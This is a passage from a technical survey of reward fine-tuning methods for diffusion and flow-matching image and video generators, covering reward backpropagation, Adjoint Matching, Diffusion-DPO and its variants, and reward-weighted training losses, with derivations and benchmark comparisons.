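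### Critics and the deterministic policy gradient

Reinforcement learning reached a similar formula through control problems. Silver and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, considered a policy $\mu_\theta$ that picks a single action $a$ in each state $s$. They proved that its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big],$$

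where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They also proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to this one as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. A deterministic policy therefore still has a gradient. It is only the estimator based on log-probabilities that stops working.

An environment rarely supplies the gradient of $Q$, so the learner trains a critic, a network that predicts $Q$ from recorded actions and rewards, and differentiates the critic instead. The critic can learn how reward depends on actions only if its data contain different actions. Silver and colleagues collected this data with a separate, noisy policy, so the randomness is in the critic's training data rather than in the policy being trained.

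For an image generator, the whole image can count as one action, so $Q$ is the reward. The critic is then a reward model such as HPSv2.1, PickScore or ImageReward, a network trained to score images using people's choices between them. In control, Nahim and colleagues list pathwise gradients through the ODE among the established ways to train flow policies online.

### Memory and the product of Jacobians

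A sampler of 25 or 40 steps is a long way to backpropagate. Number the steps from the last ($i=1$) back to the first ($i=N$), and let step $i$ move the sample from $x_{t_i}$ to $x_{t_i}-h_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the network's velocity there and $h_i$ the step size. Then

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_1A_2\cdots A_{i-1}\;h_i\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\theta},\qquad A_j=I-h_j\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_{t_j}} .$$

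Each term is the effect of changing the velocity at one step. The matrices $A_j$ are the Jacobians (tables of derivatives) of the individual steps, and they carry that effect through the remaining steps.

The first obstacle is memory. Backpropagation needs the network's internal activations from every step, and for a large model a few dozen sets do not fit on a GPU. The second is that the gradient term for each step is multiplied by a Jacobian for every later step, so in a 25-step sampler the first step's term contains 24 Jacobians. If each stretches the gradient by 20%, it grows about 80-fold, and if each shrinks it by 20%, less than half a percent remains. The effect is greatest for the early steps, which largely determine the layout of the picture.

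### Where each method cuts the path

The first methods date from 2023. AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues) keeps a long sampling chain and saves memory by training small adapters and recomputing activations instead of storing them. It also stops the gradient at random points in the chain. DRaFT (Clark and colleagues) can differentiate through the whole sampler or only through its last $K$ steps. One variant, DRaFT-LV, differentiates through only the last step. To reduce the gradient's variance, it adds a little noise to the finished image several times, repeats the last step each time and combines the gradients.

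ReFL (Xu and colleagues) stops the sampler at a random late step and jumps to the network's best guess of the clean image, $\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. The reward's gradient passes only through that step. The guess is an average over all the images that $x_t$ could still become, so it is blurry, and the reward model scores a kind of image the finished generator never produces.

DRTune (Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains several steps spread over the chain, including early ones. It blocks the gradient at the network's input, which amounts to replacing every $A_j$ with the identity matrix. The gradient then can't explode, but it leaves out how a change at one step alters the network's input at the next.

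LeapAlign keeps part of that interaction. Liang and colleagues run the full sampler without storing activations, then pick two random times $t>u$ on the path. One leap goes straight from $x_t$ to a prediction of $x_u$, and another from $x_u$ to a prediction of the finished image. The forward computation uses the true $x_u$ and $x_0$, while the gradient flows through the predictions:

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}\approx-u\frac{\partial v_u}{\partial\theta}-(t-u)\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial\theta}+\alpha\,u(t-u)\frac{\partial v_u}{\partial x_u}\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

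The last term is the interaction between the two steps. It tends to be large, so Liang and colleagues shrink it with $\alpha=0.3$ instead of deleting it. They also give less weight to leaps that land far from the true path.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, identify a weakness in LeapAlign: it takes the reward's slope at the real image but multiplies it by the derivative of a predicted one. On a long leap the two images can be far apart, and in one of their LeapAlign runs the reward collapsed just as this error became very large. Their own framework, FlowBP, has three versions. FlowBP-Sparse replays all the sampler's steps from stored velocities and recomputes only a few random ones with gradients, so the replay ends at exactly the image the sampler made. FlowBP-Bridge adds a single interaction term, as in LeapAlign.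 FlowBP-Lagrange keeps the two leaps but fits a polynomial through several velocities in each, which makes the predictions more accurate.

| Method | Image the reward model scores | Steps that learn | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Guess from a random late step | That step | Blurry input; early steps never learn |
| DRaFT-LV | Output of the last step | The last step | Early steps never learn |
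| DRTune | Guess from a late step | Several, anywhere | Blurry input; no interaction between steps |
| LeapAlign | Finished image | Two, anywhere | Error of long leaps |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished image | Several, anywhere | No interaction between steps |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished image | Several, anywhere | Only one interaction term |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished image | A few in each leap | Smaller leap error |

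### Tests of LeapAlign and FlowBP

Liang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 updates on 16 GPUs with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.308 to 0.409, while ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune reached 0.385 to 0.388. On HPSv3, a preference model that none of the methods trained on, its score rose from 13.5 to 15.8, while DanceGRPO and a later GRPO variant, MixGRPO, each reached about 14.8. MixGRPO scored higher on ImageReward (1.62 against 1.51), one of its three training rewards. All the methods had the same number of updates, which favours those that learn fastest at the start.

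A second experiment used GenEval-style prompts for training, still with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The GenEval score rose from 65% to 74%, compared with 72% for MixGRPO and 71% for DRTune. Limiting the leaps to the second half of sampling gave a lower score, which is consistent with early steps setting the layout.

Wang and colleagues compared the direct methods on three models, using general prompts and HPSv2.1 as the reward. The first three columns of numbers are HPSv2.1 scores.

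| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base | GenEval, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.287 | 63.3% |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.427 | 65.9% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.423 | 68.3% |
| DRTune | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.412 | 66.8% |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.425 | 67.4% |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.438 | 68.2% |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.439 | 68.8% |
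| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 | 0.413 | 0.432 | 69.9% |

The FlowBP versions score highest on the training reward, but the differences between methods are small compared with the gain from any of them. The GenEval scores also give some reason to doubt the emphasis on early steps, because DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, scored higher than LeapAlign and DRTune. Perhaps early steps matter mainly when the training prompts specify particular layouts, as they did in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

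Scoring the blurry guess is more clearly a problem. When Wang and colleagues made ReFL and DRTune score the finished image instead, and changed nothing else, both methods improved on all five preference and quality measures.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) treats many of these methods and the policy-gradient ones as versions of a single regression. In its analysis, reward gradients that rely on one-step guesses have low variance but are severely biased at the noisy, early steps. Policy-gradient estimates, which use only the rewards, are unbiased but become noisier as the image becomes cleaner. Policy gradients are therefore most competitive early in sampling.

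### Adjoint Matching and its noise

The shortcuts above mostly push the reward up and depend on stopping in time to keep the model close to its original form. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, begin instead with the distribution that training ought to reach:

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)} .$$

Images with high rewards become more common, and images that the original model would never produce stay absent. Training a language model with a KL penalty has the same target.

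To reach it, they use stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a random process towards a goal with the smallest penalty for steering. Here the process is the sampler, the steering is a change to its velocity, and the goal is a high reward for the finished image. The penalty is the squared size of the change, weighted by the noise schedule. It equals the KL divergence between the new and old sampling paths *from the same starting noise*, a condition that causes problems.

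Suppose half of all starting noises lead to image A, with reward 0, and half to image B, with reward 1.1. Since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3, B should end up three times as common as A. But under an ODE each starting noise leads to only one image, so there is nothing to reweight and the solution leaves the split at half and half. If the sampler instead adds enough noise that every start has an even chance of ending at A or B, reweighting from each start gives one quarter A and three quarters B, as intended.

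A sampler whose output is independent of its starting noise is called memoryless. For the straight path with noise at time 1, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' memoryless schedule is $\sigma_t=\sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$, about twice Flow-GRPO's at every $t$. They prove that, within the usual family of samplers, a model must be trained with this schedule to sample from $p^*$ at every noise level developers might later run it with, including zero.

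The noise thus does a different job from the noise in Flow-GRPO. Adjoint Matching computes no likelihoods and compares no rollouts. It generates a noisy path, takes the reward's gradient at the finished image, and carries that gradient back along the path by multiplying it by the original model's Jacobian at each step. Calling the result $g_t$, it then fits the new velocity by least squares to

$$v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,g_t .$$

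The minus sign comes from the sampler subtracting the velocity. The product of Jacobians remains, but the computation handles one step at a time without storing the activations of the whole chain. The computation is also "lean" because it omits terms of the exact gradient that average to zero at the solution.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained their own flow-matching image model on ImageReward, giving each method about the same running time. When they then sampled deterministically, DRaFT restricted to the last step had raised the HPSv2 score from 17.9 to 24.4, and Adjoint Matching at its strongest setting had raised it to 24.5. A measure of the variety among images for the same prompt fell by about half with DRaFT, from 56.5 to 27.4, and by about a third with Adjoint Matching, to 37.2.

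In *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) remove the noise and carry the gradient back along ODE paths. This avoids the very large noise at the start of sampling and speeds up convergence, but they acknowledge that the result is no longer exactly $p^*$. Carrying the gradient back over only the last step cut the time per update on FLUX.2-Klein-4B from 345 to 32 seconds. With the same quadratic penalty, it also scored higher on HPSv2 than the full version, 0.413 against 0.382.

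In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) avoid carrying the gradient back through the sampler. They generate an image with an ODE sampler, compute the reward's gradient at that image, add fresh noise to the image, and train the velocity at the noisy point towards the original velocity shifted by that gradient. This replaces the product of Jacobians with the identity matrix. Under a Gaussian assumption, they prove that the average shift still has a positive component along the true direction of improvement. They can reuse one gradient for several noisy copies of an image, and the method still worked when training images came from only five sampling steps.

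### Rewards that have no slope

The main objection to this approach is that many useful rewards have no gradient. A count of objects is a whole number, so a slight change to the pixels leaves it unchanged. The same is true of the number of wrong letters on a sign and of a person's judgment that one image is better than another. All three are versions of the threshold example.

A human verdict has no gradient, but developers rarely ask people to score images during training. They use a preference model instead, which is a differentiable network. DanceGRPO trained on such a model's scores without using their gradients, so it discarded available information.

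Rewards based on counts or text are harder to use this way. A trainer could learn a smooth approximation of the reward, or fit a critic to scored samples, as in control. The critic would need varied samples, which an ODE sampler would supply from different seeds without any likelihoods, so this approach doesn't require a stochastic policy in the strict sense. Some methods already learn a value function. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes one of them, VGG-Flow, as training the change in velocity to match the value function's gradient. But VGG-Flow still starts from a differentiable reward. Liang and colleagues leave non-differentiable rewards to future work and suggest value models as a possible approach. TDM-R1, a method for few-step generators, handles such rewards by learning a substitute reward.

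How much performance a differentiable stand-in loses depends on how well it matches the real goal. LeapAlign's GenEval experiment used a general preference score in place of the benchmark's own check. Accuracy rose from 20% to 30% on relative position and from 67% to 73% on counting. Flow-GRPO, which used the check itself as its reward, raised both to at least 95% on a different model with a similar overall starting score. A reward-only method that Lee and colleagues redesigned reached an overall GenEval score of 97%. When Liang and colleagues compared methods using the same preference reward, MixGRPO reached 80% on counting, higher than LeapAlign. None of these experiments tested a stand-in built specifically for counting, which might do much better. For now, a developer who can check an output by program but cannot differentiate the check has good reason to use a policy gradient.

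### Following a reward model into its mistakes

Even when a reward is differentiable, its gradient may be too informative. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that reward models are neural networks and so are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small, well-chosen changes that produce a badly wrong output. A common way to find such changes is to follow the network's gradient with respect to its input, and reward backpropagation passes the same gradient to the generator. A policy gradient can exploit a flaw only after the sampler happens to produce an image that shows it.

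Guo and colleagues found that DRaFT and ReFL tended to produce overly bright, flashy images that often matched the prompt less well. They also measured coverage, which indicates how much of the original model's range of images survives training. Coverage was 0.08 for DRaFT and 0.05 for ReFL. One version of their own method reached a slightly higher reward than either, with coverage of 0.14, and a version with a lower reward had coverage of 0.38. All of these methods use the reward's gradient, so the loss of coverage depends heavily on how training is restrained.

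Liang and colleagues limit it by ignoring the reward of any image that already scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the ImageReward score from 1.51 to 1.39, and even the HPSv2.1 score that the model was training on fell slightly. Black-box training can have the same problem, as DanceGRPO's oily-looking FLUX images showed. Training with the reward's gradient probably produces such images sooner, which makes it harder to stop at the right time. A target like $p^*$ protects better, although it does not correct the reward model. An image with an undeserved score of $r$ still becomes more common by a factor proportional to $e^r$, but only if the original model could have produced it.

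## Learning from preference pairs

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, in which a person or a program has marked one output as better. The pairs can be old and can come from a different model, so the best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no sampling during training. It still needs a stochastic policy, because its loss contains the probability of each output, which is hard to compute for diffusion and flow-matching models.

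### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models. They started from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

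Here $c$ is the prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Now define

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is zero only when $p_\theta=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. With $\beta=1$ it is the target distribution of Adjoint Matching.

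Computing $Z(c)$ would require a sum over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only the difference in reward matters. Both outputs share a prompt, so $\log Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the trainable model in place of $p^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

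$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

Training no longer needs a separate reward model, because the log-ratio replaces it, or rollouts, because the average runs over stored pairs. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two of which the trainer must differentiate. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

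These log-probabilities are easy to compute for a language model, but computing them for a flow-matching model requires integrating the divergence of the velocity field. A predictor that returns a single answer has no usable probabilities, so DPO does not work for it.

### The ELBO and the direction of its error

To avoid the intractable sum over all the denoising paths to an image, the ELBO (evidence lower bound) averages over paths that are easy to generate, namely those that the forward process $q$ produces by adding noise to the image:

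$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]=\log p_\theta(x_0)-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the true log-likelihood. As *DiPOD* (2026) notes, the two are equal only if the forward process's paths have the same distribution as the model's paths to that image.

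The ELBO is computable because it reduces to a weighted denoising error. *V-GRPO* (2026) gives a general formula, which for the straight path of a flow-matching model becomes

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)=C-\mathbb{E}_{t,x_1}\left[\frac{1}{t(1-t)}\,\big\|\hat x_1-x_1\big\|^2\right],$$

where $x_1$ is the noise added to the image, $\hat x_1$ is the network's estimate of it, and $C$ does not depend on the parameters. A trainer can estimate this by adding noise to a stored image and measuring the prediction error, without running a sampler. The same stand-in also works inside a policy gradient, while a method called DiffusionNFT avoids estimating likelihoods at all.

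Knowing that the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood helps less with preference pairs than in ordinary training. Raising the ELBO of a preferred image raises a lower bound on its log-likelihood, but lowering the ELBO of a rejected image may leave its log-likelihood unchanged. *DiPOD* also derives an upper bound, and lowering that bound far enough would force the likelihood down. DPO compares two models, each with its own gap between ELBO and log-likelihood, so the estimated log-ratio can be too high or too low.

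### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out their derivation, which begins by treating the whole denoising path as the output. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models and cancels, so the log-ratio of a path is a sum over its steps:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}.$$

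A stored image comes without its path, so Diffusion-DPO defines the image's implicit reward as an average over the paths that could have produced it. This puts an average inside the convex function $-\log\sigma$. By Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside cannot lower the loss, so the trainer minimises an upper bound. It can then pick one random step per pair and multiply that step's term by $T$ instead of evaluating every step.

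Sampling the model's own paths to a given image is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO uses the forward process's paths instead. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) states that this is an approximation. Unlike with Jensen's inequality, its error has no guaranteed direction. After the substitution, the average log-ratio of a path is exactly $\text{ELBO}_\theta-\text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}$.

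Each step is Gaussian, so its average log-ratio is a difference between squared errors. If $e$ is the squared error of a noise prediction, the final loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\text{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The weight $\omega_t$ comes from the noise schedule, but implementations often make it constant, which makes the loss correspond less closely to the ELBO. Many also use the same noise and the same $t$ for both images, so that an unusually hard draw affects both sides of the comparison. *MedicalDPO* (2026), which trains a model to turn CT scans into PET scans, does this.

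This loss doesn't depend on how the model samples, so developers can train with it and deploy an ODE sampler without adding noise or correcting the drift. They still need an estimate of relative likelihood, and the one used here is rough. According to *Linear-DPO* (2026), the work on DSPO found estimation errors in the adaptation and replaced its objective with one closer to the pretraining objective.

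Suppose $\beta T\omega_t=10$ and the original model has an error of 1.00 on the preferred image and 0.80 on the rejected one.

| Model | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Difference in brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After update A | 0.94 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.313 |
| After update B | 1.05 | 1.10 | −0.25 | 0.079 |

The loss depends only on changes from the original model, so it does not matter that the rejected image was easier to denoise at the start. Update A does what the developer wants. Update B makes the model worse at denoising both images, yet its loss is much lower than Update A's.

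### Likelihood displacement

Language models trained with DPO often show the same pattern as update B, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses fell, even on test data. This can harm performance in mathematics, where few responses are correct, so probability lost by a correct response will likely go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

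One explanation is that the two responses in a pair are often similar, so an update that makes one less likely also affects the other. Similarly, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that raising the probability of a response also raised that of close paraphrases.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) links displacement to the KL penalty. If $u$ is an output's new probability divided by its original one, the penalty averages $u\log u$ over the original model's outputs. This function is lowest at $u\approx0.37$, so an individual output's term in the penalty is smallest when its probability has fallen well below the original. Replacing it with a function that is lowest at $u=1$ should make displacement less likely.

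In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in image models. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the denoising errors on both preferred and rejected images tended to rise while the margin between them widened. A higher denoising error means a lower ELBO, not necessarily a lower likelihood, but with long training the images also developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

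Their remedy limits how hard training pushes on the rejected image. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the preferred image's error and raises the rejected image's error, with weight $\lambda$ on the latter, changes the preferred image's error by about

$$-\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big).$$

If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive, the two errors tend to rise and fall together, and too large a $\lambda$ increases the error on the preferred image. Keeping $\lambda$ below $\|g_w\|^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$ prevents this. Computing this limit exactly increased training time by 72%, so Fu and colleagues approximate it from gradients at the network's output and add a safety margin. This takes almost no extra time, but they acknowledge that the approximation can fail where the loss curves sharply.

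The table gives average scores from the preference model ImageReward on one set of test prompts.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

The safeguard made a large difference to the older model but very little to SDXL. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) measured a larger benefit from Diffusion-DPO itself on SDXL, where it raised ImageReward from 0.67 to 0.96 on prompts from the same benchmark. These scores come from an automatic judge, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings.

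### Flow-DPO and D3PO

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended Diffusion-DPO to flow-matching video models as Flow-DPO. Members of the same team later compared Flow-DPO with Flow-GRPO. On a straight path, the squared error in the predicted noise is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the predicted velocity. Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives the same comparison of four errors, with velocity errors in place of noise errors and $\beta(1-t)^2$ in place of $\beta$.

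This weighting approaches zero at high noise levels, which lets the model move furthest from the original there. Liu and colleagues found that it led to reward hacking, and they got better results with a constant $\beta$. Neither weighting matches the ELBO's, which is proportional to $(1-t)/t$ when written in terms of velocity errors. The constant-$\beta$ version is therefore best understood as a useful training loss rather than an accurate likelihood estimate.

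Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on professional annotators' comparisons of 182,000 pairs of videos. They used the reward model to relabel the training pairs, and again to compare the trained video models with the original. On one set of prompts, the constant-$\beta$ model won 91% of comparisons on visual quality, 81% on motion and 68% on agreement with the prompt. The model trained with the derived weighting won 88% on visual quality and 91% on motion, but only 28% on agreement with the prompt.

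On VBench, a separate benchmark, the constant-$\beta$ model scored 83.4 overall, against 83.2 for the original and 80.9 for the derived weighting. By this more independent measure, Flow-DPO barely improved the videos overall. Liu and colleagues also report that human evaluators preferred the constant-$\beta$ model. Training for too long seriously damaged quality, so the researchers trained small adapters instead of the whole network.

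*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced D3PO, which instead keeps the Gaussian probabilities of the sampler's steps. A person compares two finished images, and D3PO treats every step on the path to the preferred image as better than the corresponding step on the other path. It then applies the DPO loss to one pair of steps at a time, because processing whole paths would take more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory. Some steps towards a good image may well be poor, and D3PO reinforces those too.

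D3PO doesn't need an ELBO, but it needs a stochastic sampler because an ODE sampler's steps have no densities to compare. It also needs the recorded paths, so Yang and colleagues generated new images in every round of training. In a human evaluation of how well images matched their prompts, D3PO received 55.7% of preferences, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 18.7% for fine-tuning with a reward-weighted loss.

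### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Diffusion-DPO and Flow-DPO can train entirely on stored pairs, which limits what they can learn. In the threshold example, a dataset whose outputs all fall below 1 contains no preferences to learn from. A policy trained with policy gradients would eventually generate an output above 1 if it had enough spread. Stored pairs also become less relevant as training changes the model, which *SAIL* (2026) describes as a growing divergence between the data and the model's behaviour.

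In the table above, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 a great deal but made SDXL worse. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) found the same pattern and attributes it partly to the training set, Pick-a-Pic, whose images were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's output but worse than SDXL's.

Diffusion-DPO nevertheless improved SDXL with those images. A comparison between two mediocre images can still show which features people like, and the model can take those features further than any image in the dataset does. Training on stored human judgments also avoids relying on a reward model that may be wrong. However, a reward model can score outputs for new prompts and be reused for several rounds of training, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

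The more direct solution is to generate new pairs during training. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) does this for video by generating two candidates from different starting noises and using a ranking model to choose between them. Random starting noise is enough here because the loss uses only the finished videos, not the sampler's step probabilities, so an ODE sampler can supply the pairs.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested online training on images. For each prompt, the model generated eight candidates in ten sampling steps, five automatic scorers ranked them, and the model was trained on the best and the worst. On SDXL, with one set of test prompts, images from online DPO beat the original model's in 74% of comparisons, averaged over the scorers. Fine-tuning on only the best candidates beat the original in just 43%, probably because ten-step images are poor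 examples to imitate. Their defects matter less in a pair because both images share them, much as images in a GRPO group do. The same five scorers were used to rank the training pairs and evaluate the results, so the 74% partly measures how well the model learned to raise their scores.

Hu and colleagues also question the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Their method trains the generative model to win comparisons against its previous version while staying near the original. It raised the average win rate to 78%.

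Generating new pairs during training requires both the rollouts and the judge that DPO removed. *SAIL* describes methods that rely less on the judge by using the trained model's own implicit reward, but a model that ranks images wrongly will then reinforce its mistake. *Diffusion-APO* pairs a newly generated video with a stored one that people have already labelled. The new video counts as rejected if the stored one was labelled good, and as preferred if the stored one was labelled bad. This needs no judge during training, but it gives the wrong label whenever the new video is better than a stored one labelled good.

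## Weighting the model's own training loss by reward

Several methods do reinforcement learning with a flow-matching model's ordinary training loss, which doesn't require likelihoods. The model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and each score determines how its output influences the loss.

Weighting the loss by reward has strong advantages. Training on new samples avoids the limits of stored preference pairs, and the reward can be a black box. Since the loss uses only finished outputs, a developer can generate them with any sampler, including the fast ODE sampler the deployed model will use.

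### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest version multiplies each output's training loss by a positive weight that grows with its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{R(x_0)/\beta}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $x_0$ comes from the current model, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour high rewards. At each noisy point, least squares fits the weighted average of the velocities through that point. Ordinary flow matching would learn the same average from a dataset in which each output appeared in proportion to its weight. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the trained model therefore samples from a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$. This distribution has the same form as the target of Adjoint Matching and DPO, but the trainer reaches it without estimating any likelihood. Nahim and colleagues note that many methods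 for learning from a fixed dataset of actions are based on such a distribution, with an action's expected total reward in the exponent.

Rejection fine-tuning is the special case in which outputs that pass a test get weight 1 and the rest get weight 0. Either way, a low weight reduces a poor output's influence but cannot push the model away from it.

A worse problem is that rewards can collapse when the process is repeated over many rounds. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this happened almost immediately with an image model when the loss had no term for learning from bad samples. Language models behave differently, and rejection fine-tuning is a strong baseline for them.

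A failed experiment by McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, suggests part of the cause. They tried to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward based on JPEG compression. To find out why this failed, they gave every image the same weight, which removes the reward. In theory the model should then stay the same, because it is only learning to imitate itself, but its images deteriorated within a few hundred epochs.

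McAllister and colleagues blame the collapse on classifier-free guidance. Guidance sharpens images by starting from the model's prediction without the prompt and moving towards, and usually past, its prediction with the prompt. Guided images do not come from the distribution that the model represents, so training on them changes the model even without a reward. Weak guidance led to blurry images, and strong guidance to saturated colours and geometric artefacts. But guidance can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues trained without it and still saw a collapse.

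### Learning from good and bad samples together

DiffusionNFT (the last three letters stand for negative-aware fine-tuning) starts by turning the reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that an image is good. Imagine sorting the old model's images into two piles, so that an image with $r=0.8$ has an 80% chance of joining the good pile. The piles have the distributions

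$$p^+(x)=\frac{r(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)}{\mathbb{E}[r]},\qquad p^-(x)=\frac{(1-r(x))\,p_{\text{old}}(x)}{1-\mathbb{E}[r]} .$$

The average reward $r$ in the good pile exceeds the old model's average by $\text{Var}(r)/\mathbb{E}[r]$, so a model that generated from $p^+$ would improve on the old model whenever rewards vary. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the good pile, but DiffusionNFT also uses the bad pile.

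Let $v^+$ and $v^-$ be the velocity fields that flow matching would learn from the two piles, and let $\bar r(x_t)$ be the average $r$ of the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $x_t$. Velocities are averages, so $v_{\text{old}}=\bar r\,v^++(1-\bar r)\,v^-$. Rearranging gives the improvement direction

$$\Delta=\bar r\,(v^+-v_{\text{old}})=(1-\bar r)\,(v_{\text{old}}-v^-).$$

The direction towards the good pile is therefore also the direction away from the bad one. At that noisy point, $\Delta$ is also the covariance between $r$ and the velocity target $x_1-x_0$. It is zero when all the images that could have produced the point have the same reward, much as a policy gradient is zero when all outputs earn the same reward.

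Computing $\Delta$ directly would take extra networks. Zheng and colleagues instead train one network $v_\theta$ alongside a frozen copy of the old one, and define

$$v_\theta^+=v_{\text{old}}+b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v_\theta^-=v_{\text{old}}-b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $b$ is a constant (they call it $\beta$). The loss fits one combination to good samples and its mirror image to bad ones:

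$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\big\|v_\theta^+-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2+(1-r)\,\big\|v_\theta^--(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

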